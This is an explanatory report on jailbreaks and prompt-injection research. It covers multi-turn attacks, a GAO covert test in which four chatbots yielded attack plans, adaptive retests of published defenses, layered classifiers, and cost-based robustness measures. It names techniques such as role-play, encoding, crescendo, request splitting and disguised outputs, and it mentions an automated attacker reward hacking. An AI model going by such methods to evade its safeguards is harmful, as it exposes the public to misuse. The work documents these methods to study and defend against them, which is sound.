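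*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts pursuing the same kinds of harmful goals. The reason is less clear. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), one multi-turn method may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or a larger search budget. Extra attempts alone can raise the chance of success considerably. By the formula for repeated attempts, five independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-prompt rate would succeed at least once about 13% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the refusals.

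Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a security product, Cisco AI Defense, which it says the findings are meant to inform. Its conclusion that companies need protection outside the model is also an argument for buying such protection. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but Cisco chose the prompts, partly for their high success rates, and used its own process to judge which attacks had succeeded. The percentages come from a deliberately difficult test, so they don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers.

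The study also covered models without the filters and instructions that companies add to their products. In *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Cisco's Amy Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it." The study does not measure how much they help.

### A covert test by government investigators

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to a report it published on November 18, 2026. It randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about mass casualties and two to one about economic harm. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators used the consumer versions available at the time, from the Claude 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 generations.

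All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators then used known types of attack, including role-play, encoding, disguised purposes and crescendo, and obtained an attack plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan. After doing research, visiting sites and consulting experts, it judged the plans largely viable, though some contained errors.

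The models kept refusing some prompts after the first refusal gave way. One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the prompts with the GAO. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, about a third produced benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections to something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards worked almost every time, yet the investigators got what they wanted. Both can be true, because a person can assemble a harmful plan from answers that look harmless individually. A success rate based on judging each answer separately will miss this.

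Monitoring did little to interrupt the testing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after it ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO couldn't determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

The test used only one scenario per chatbot, so it can't rank the companies or yield a success rate. The GAO accepted both limits. The test does show that people with time and a fixed goal could get past the safeguards of all four products. This finding is narrower than Cisco's but closer to the situation the safeguards exist for.

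All four companies said they had since improved their products. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. The new model refused the requests behind the three original responses that OpenAI had judged to fall short of its policies. The V4-Pro test shows that developers can't assume known failures have been fixed, so this replay is a useful check. But it doesn't test how the new model responds when a user changes approach after a refusal, as the investigators did.

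### Whether the answers add anything

A jailbreak does harm only to the extent that the answer makes the attacker's task easier. A high attack success rate therefore overstates the danger if the answers are wrong or if the attacker could have found them in a minute with a search engine.

On quality, early jailbreak research had little to offer. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and didn't check whether it was correct. Checking is difficult, because few people are qualified to grade instructions for a weapon, and following the instructions to see whether they work is out of the question. Nikolić and colleagues taught models to refuse mathematics and biology for this reason. Those questions have known answers, so the researchers could measure how much accuracy a jailbreak cost:

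Jailbreak tax = (accuracy before refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before refusal training

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, counting only the questions the model attempts. If a model was right 90% of the time before refusal training and is right on 45% of the questions it attempts under a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The highest tax measured was 92%, for methods that substantially rewrote the question. Many-shot jailbreaking, which leaves the question as it is, reduced accuracy very little. A jailbreak can therefore score well on an ordinary test and still produce mostly useless answers.

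Newer models can keep most of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models at Anthropic, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. The questions were multiple choice, so they don't show how well a jailbroken model would guide someone through a long practical project. Even so, developers can't rely on a jailbreak to make a model's answers worse. Struppek and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

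None of these studies measured uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the other resources available to them. Uplift is harder to measure because researchers would have to give one group the jailbroken model and another group ordinary search tools, set both the same task, and compare the quality of their results and the time they took.

The GAO came closest to addressing this. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the agency acknowledged the details in the plans were "not novel" and that many were on the internet. It saw speed as the main benefit to an attacker, since plans that could have taken weeks or months took hours. It added that the chatbots could suggest ideas that would be hard to find through basic research.

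Anthropic objected that the GAO had no baseline and so could not measure uplift. The objection is sound, because "weeks or months" is the GAO's estimate and no comparison group worked without a chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) adds that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to make the plans, which makes the chatbots' contribution harder to isolate. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of its investigation. Its claim about speed is plausible, because chatbots are good at collecting and organizing scattered information, but the size of the effect is unknown.

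The objection applies more strongly to some of Cisco's results. Single prompts succeeded most often at eliciting hate speech and profanity, and a person who wants an insult can write one without help. A model that fails only on such content poses a different risk from one that gives expert help with a weapon, even if both have the same attack success rate.

Uplift also depends on the model, so a low figure today would soon be out of date. The jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 now works on V4-Pro, and if it still works on later models that contain more knowledge, the same text will give an attacker more help.

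## Published defenses retested by attackers who knew how they worked

Researchers often test a new defense with existing attacks that were built to beat earlier systems, so a good score may mean only that those attacks don't suit the new defense. Since 2016, several teams have checked this by studying how published defenses work and building an attack for each one. Nearly all of the defenses did much worse in these retests than in their original papers.

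### Image classifiers

The first retests involved image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by computing the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. They shift the pixels slightly in the direction that moves the output most toward a wrong label, recompute the gradient, and repeat. This search works much like training, except that it changes the image instead of the network's weights.

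Defensive distillation, an early defense, trains a second network to imitate the probabilities that a first network assigns to each label, in the hope of reducing the blind spots that attackers exploit. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) then presented three new attacks, which succeeded on every image.

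Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of labeling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten such methods. One of them trained the classifier to put altered images in a category of their own. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had designed to fool an undefended classifier. They then designed images against the defended classifier in the same way, so the images also had to avoid the new category. This succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion. All ten methods failed against an attacker who targeted them, although two made attacks harder on simple images.

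Some defenses looked strong because they made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. If a defense passes each image through a step that has no usable gradient, an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defenses accepted at one leading conference relied on this effect. One of their attacks replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Their attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly.

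A form of adversarial training did hold up. At each stage of training, it searches for the most damaging small change to each image and trains the current network to label the altered image correctly. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its creators' claims. The network still labeled 47% of images correctly under attack, whereas a standard network correctly labels 95% of unaltered images of the same kind. The method protects only weakly against other kinds of distortion.

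By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed a defense for image classifiers also reported an adaptive attack on it, meaning one designed for that specific defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested 13 of these defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them. Many of the defenses' creators had reused an attack adapted to an older defense without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but each needed its own adjustments, and the researchers concluded that this work can't be fully automated. They contacted the creators of all 13 defenses. One didn't reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

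### Go programs and newly trained opponents

Most of these attackers could inspect the whole network, which users of a closed chatbot can't do. In experiments with the board game Go, attackers could find out how the defended program would play in any position, but they couldn't see its weights.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the cyclic attack, which can beat the strongest Go programs even though they play far better than any person. During the attack, the Go program builds a ring of stones and fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. One of the paper's authors learned the attack and beat several of these programs without a computer's help.

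Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The developer of KataGo, the leading open-source program, had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. The researchers themselves put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it learned to beat the adversary. They also built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

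| Defense | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

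Visits measure how much the defended program searches ahead before it moves. More searching often helped the program. One adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A different adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits.

The defenses stopped the attacks they had trained on. Training on extra positions made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary, and the other version beat all of its earlier opponents after nine rounds of training. But most of the new adversaries won with variations on the cyclic attack that a human player would find no harder to handle than the original. The programs had apparently learned to recognize particular rings but not the general reason rings are dangerous.

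Most of these attacks took little computing power compared with building the program. The adversary with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. Over the nine rounds, though, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A developer can therefore fix a known weakness with relatively little computing power, but needs much more to find the next one before an attacker does.

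### Twelve defenses for language models

Go is a favorable setting for a defender because the rules limit every move and the program is already extremely good at the game, whereas language models have to handle almost any text. Yet researchers now test defenses for language models less rigorously than they tested image classifiers a decade ago, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Many use a fixed collection of old jailbreaks or run a standard automated attack without adapting it to the defense.

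The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defenses fall into four groups:

- Prompting defenses add text that reminds the model what it should do or which parts of its input it can trust.
- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of known attacks.
- Filters are separate models that try to recognize and block malicious text.
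- Secret-knowledge defenses run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, such as whether the model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious document.

The attackers used four kinds of search, all of which repeatedly propose an attack, score it, and build on the best results:

- Gradient-based search estimates which changes of wording would make the model more likely to comply.
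- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write prompts that score well against the defense.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human testers write prompts, watch how the system responds, and revise them.

For each defense, the researchers picked the methods that seemed most likely to work. This table gives the share of target tasks or requests on which attacks succeeded, except for Data Sentinel, where the adaptive figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's:

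| Group | Defense | Earlier attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 0% | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
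| Filter | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | 0% | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The tests differed between defenses, so readers can't use the table to rank them. The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four filters come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Nasr and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95% when the attacks were adapted to the defenses. The starting rate depended heavily on the underlying model. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, on which the old attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the old attacks succeeded 30% of the time without a defense and 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting offered that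 model almost no protection even before anyone adapted an attack to it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. Evolutionary search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The defenses may have given partial protection, but the difference could also be partly due to chance, because the researchers ran the search only once per task and its results varied a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would produce high success rates on this model too.

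PIGuard resisted attack best among the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of legitimate tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. A filter can always block more attacks by blocking more of everything, so an attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes.

Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped only a little against the search. MELON runs a model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model tries to take the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to hidden instructions. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

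Automated attackers can also reward hack. The model attacking StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a tendency of language models but revealed little about the defense, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, people tried to make an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, follow hidden instructions. Participants beat every challenge. On 29 scenarios also tested with evolutionary search, at least one person succeeded each time, while the search succeeded on 69%. That comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

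Most submissions to the contest failed. When GPT-5 Mini was protected by Prompt Sandwiching, for example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked.

### Why training on known attacks did not carry over

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all rely on the idea that a model trained on enough varied attacks will learn to resist new ones. Such generalization works well in much of machine learning. For example, a program trained on thousands of cat photographs can recognize a new cat because the new photograph resembles the old ones and nobody has altered it to fool the program.

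An attacker looks for inputs that do not resemble the training examples. Nasr and colleagues argue that public collections of attacks are small enough for a model to overfit to them, learning the features of those examples instead of what defines an attack. Claude v1.3 may have done this when it refused a harmless request written in the format of a role-play jailbreak.

The researchers point to one exception, the adversarial training that held up on image classifiers. It generated new attacks against the current version of the network throughout training rather than using a fixed list. It protected the network against the kinds of attack generated during training.

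The Go experiments suggest that training against fresh attacks isn't always enough. After nine rounds of it, KataGo was still vulnerable to a tenth attack. A likely reason is that the image defense had to cover only tiny changes to a given picture, which training can search fairly thoroughly, whereas a Go adversary can choose among a vast number of strategies. Attacks written in ordinary language are closer to the Go case.

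### What attackers learn from failed attempts

An attacker who starts without detailed knowledge of a language model's defense can learn about it from the model's replies. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much this helps. They built 21 scenarios in which a model must do a task while following a rule, such as protecting a password or reviewing a paper without accepting a forged score. Another model attacks it for up to 15 rounds. The attacker has access to every earlier attempt and reply, while the defender starts each round with no record of them.

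The researchers used three models as both attackers and defenders, for a total of 945 contests:

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The attack success rate was still rising at the last round, so a longer test would probably have found more failures.

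A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence than these figures that the attackers learned from their attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while those without that history succeeded in none, although both had 15 tries. The earlier figures alone don't prove learning, because fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed about 14% of the time, close to the result for Gemini.

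Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios to favor ones in which attacks succeed over several rounds, which partly explains the size of the increase after round 1. Other tasks might show a smaller increase. The defenders also couldn't use real tools, and most pairings of models had only five contests per scenario.

When the researchers replayed 62 successful attacks, each a sequence of prompts, the attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally beaten but in only 12% on the other two models. A developer who tests a new model with attacks collected from a different one could therefore miss most of the attacks that would work on it.

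Giving the defender a memory cut the attackers' success from 57% to 31% on three scenarios. An attacker can get around the memory by starting a new session, as these attackers normally did, but a company might recover some of the benefit by linking sessions from the same account.

Adding a short instruction for the defender to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it also helped in some cases. Across six scenarios, attacks succeeded in 26% of contests with the addition and 41% without it. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 out of 90 to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 out of 45. The attacker wrote new prompts against the changed instructions, so this is better evidence than a test that reused old attacks. However, each contest had at most 15 rounds, which made the test much less demanding than the one that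 Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had failed.

### Whether the attackers had too much money

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and they say they were not trying to measure how hard each defense is to break. One could object that this standard is unrealistic. A defense that takes an attacker a week to break may still be worth having, because many attackers would give up or choose another target.

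The researchers' reply comes from computer security, where testers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a weak attacker doesn't make a defense look strong. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as with good encryption. But they distinguish a computation that no existing technology could finish from one that needs a cluster of ordinary graphics chips for 24 hours.

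Retests by attackers who know how a defense works are good evidence against claims that it stops nearly all attacks. They don't show whether the defense is worth installing for a company, and the researchers say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers. In production systems that combine several filters, much of the benefit comes from making attacks take more effort.

The paper suggests that many of the attacks took little effort. Evolutionary search could send up to 800 queries per task. Counting only the tasks where it succeeded against a defended model, the median ranged from 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. The search also received the model's replies and, for filters, a score for how suspicious each attempt looked, which many real attackers would not see. Reinforcement learning was more demanding, with 32 sessions of five attempts each for every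 target.

### Whether the researchers chose easy targets

A collection of failed defenses can mislead if researchers retest only the defenses that look weak, or publish only the successful attacks. The work on image classifiers largely avoids the first problem. Carlini and Wagner retested the detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them. Athalye and colleagues examined every defense at their chosen conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except those with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose peer-reviewed defenses that illustrated different ideas, and reported results for all their initial choices.

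The selection in *The Attacker Moves Second* is less systematic. The researchers chose 12 well-known defenses covering a range of techniques, but they give no rule that would have determined the choice in advance. They left out defenses in which an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, because hidden instructions can't add a step to an existing plan and the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that this approach suits only a limited set of tasks and makes agents noticeably less useful. Those are real drawbacks, but because of the omission, the 12 failures do not show that every kind of defense against prompt injection fails.

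Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four image studies and *The Attacker Moves Second*, so these retests aren't fully independent. The attackers were also unusually skilled, and few criminals have Carlini's experience. But a different team ran the Go experiments, and contest participants with a wide range of skill beat the language-model defenses. Nasr and colleagues add that retests in other areas, including methods for making models forget dangerous knowledge, have had similar results.

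In *New prompt injection papers*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubts that reliable defenses against prompt injection will arrive soon. He recommends a rule from Meta that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three things in one session: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see private files could not send messages without approval. The rule excludes some useful products, but it limits the damage from a successful attack even when the model fails to recognize the attack.

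## Layered filters and how far they raised the cost of an attack

Attackers beat all 12 published defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested, but mostly one at a time. The companies with the best-protected chatbots run several safeguards together, so an attack has to get past all of them.

### How the layers fit together

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a chemical weapon. An input classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or harmless, checks the request first and can block it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse. If the main model answers, an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off.

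Account enforcement works over a longer period, because users who repeatedly set off the classifiers can lose their accounts. With vetted access, the developer reserves its least restricted service for people whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help and requires extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Vetting can also allow a developer to make its public filters stricter, because security researchers have another way to get their work done.

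A block at any layer stops the attempt, so the attacker needs every layer to fail at once. Take a made-up system in which the input classifier misses 10% of attacks, the main model complies with 20%, and the output classifier misses 10%. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002

The attack succeeds once in 500 attempts on average. If the company closes an account after 20 attempts, the attacker has about a 4% chance of succeeding with each account.

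Now suppose the attacker finds a disguise that the main model understands but the classifiers usually don't. Each classifier misses 90% of the disguised attacks, and the main model complies as often as before:

0.90 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.162

The attacker now needs about six attempts on average and has a 97% chance of succeeding within 20. Account enforcement also weakens, because classifiers that miss the attacks produce few reports. Multiplying the layers' usual failure rates therefore gives the correct overall failure rate only if an attack that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

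### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes input and output classifiers that Anthropic built to protect Claude. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

The researchers used a model without refusal training to write requests and answers in every category on the list. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks. They added harmless material to reduce false alarms, then fine-tuned language models on the collection. After each fragment of text, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a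 threshold. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten, even at half the detail of an unprotected model's. One method seemed to, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

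The prototype's strictness makes this result less impressive, because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. Few customers would accept that.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of layers:

| Protection | Attack success rate, per prompt |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
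| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. Refusal training made little difference to these prompts, but each classifier blocked most of the remaining attacks.

The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this result to illustrate why partial success may not be enough for a long project. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. The calculation leaves out other sources of information and treats the steps as independent, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

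An improved version of the classifiers was much more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

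Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week in February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Successful techniques included encoding text and replacing revealing words with harmless ones.

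Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who repeatedly set them off. These points are fair, but the universal jailbreak still showed that the 4.4% measured on a prepared set of attacks did not predict what people could find in a week.

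### A shared weakness and a cheaper design

In later tests, Anthropic found a weakness much like the disguise in the made-up example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and had the model disguise its answer. The input classifier could check only the pieces, and the output classifier could check only the disguised answer.

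The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got harmful detail on more than five of eight questions. The exchange classifier roughly halved the number of these found per thousand attempts but cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced.

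Checking in two stages reduces the compute the filters need. A lightweight first check screens every conversation and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

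This pairing comes closer to the example with independent layers. On a collection of past jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. A likely reason is that the probe uses the main model's own processing, so text that the main model can interpret is harder to hide from the probe.

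| System | Computing cost relative to first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less computing power. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions. At the first generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably harder to break, but one discovery is too little evidence to show by how much.

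Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. They also measured a rate of 0.073% for the first-generation design, which is a better baseline and shows a much smaller improvement.

Nobody in the paid testing program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may have similar weaknesses that its testers lacked the time or tools to find.

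Filters can also push attackers toward methods that make the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up requests and disguised the output reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.

### Expert time as a measure

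The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. To get answers about biological misuse from the earlier model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

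AISI links progress in this area to additional layers, including Constitutional Classifiers, and to developers' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. But two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the same report describes recent systems that could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Even on a single model, experts needed much less time to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse.

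More capable models were not noticeably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

The expert time an attack takes also depends on the available tools. The seven-hour figure predates Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that AISI introduced in February 2026 and that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool may need far less expert time, but would still have to pay for computing and keep access to the model.

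### FAR.AI's prices for four models

FAR.AI measured the effort an attack took in dollars. For the July 2026 *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, encodings and false claims of authority. Most came from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

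The researchers tried all 1,500 attacks on each model, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tested each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain only if it worked on at least half. Attacks that also passed a second round were tested on the full set of 72 requests, where FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak was 75%.

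| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Attacking the two strongest models cost at least about 245 times as much as attacking Grok and 51 times as much as attacking Gemini. These costs come from the random search alone. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably have needed only one or two tries.

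The strong results may have surprised Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. He had until recently been fairly pessimistic about effective defenses against this kind of misuse, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

Newer models did not improve in every domain. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they included at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. This could happen if a developer added protection for only one subject.

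FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results, which requires a model to resist known or easily discovered versions of these attacks in all the tested domains. Timm and colleagues stress that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Failing it is more informative than meeting it, because other companies already run defenses that stop these attacks.

### What the prices leave out

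The most important omission is dynamic attacks, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the searches by Nasr and colleagues, which adjust to a model's responses. FAR.AI left them out because running a separate search for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

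The omission therefore matters most for the two models that did best. The $14,200 is a lower bound on the cost of random search with FAR.AI's toolkit, so another method might find a jailbreak for less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

As with any run of failures, 1,000 random attacks can also miss rare successes, and the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations.

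The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without them would have to build them or find another method, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attack would cost a criminal. Other ways of calculating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

The automatic graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked, and wrongly counted about 2% of failures as successes. The true number of universal jailbreaks may therefore be higher. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help an attacker more than other sources.

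iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure on Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. The report gives no rates, but the finding fits AISI's experience. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, which could create a conflict of interest, although an Nvidia model had the worst prompt injection result on the tracker.

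### Whether cost is a better measure than pass or fail

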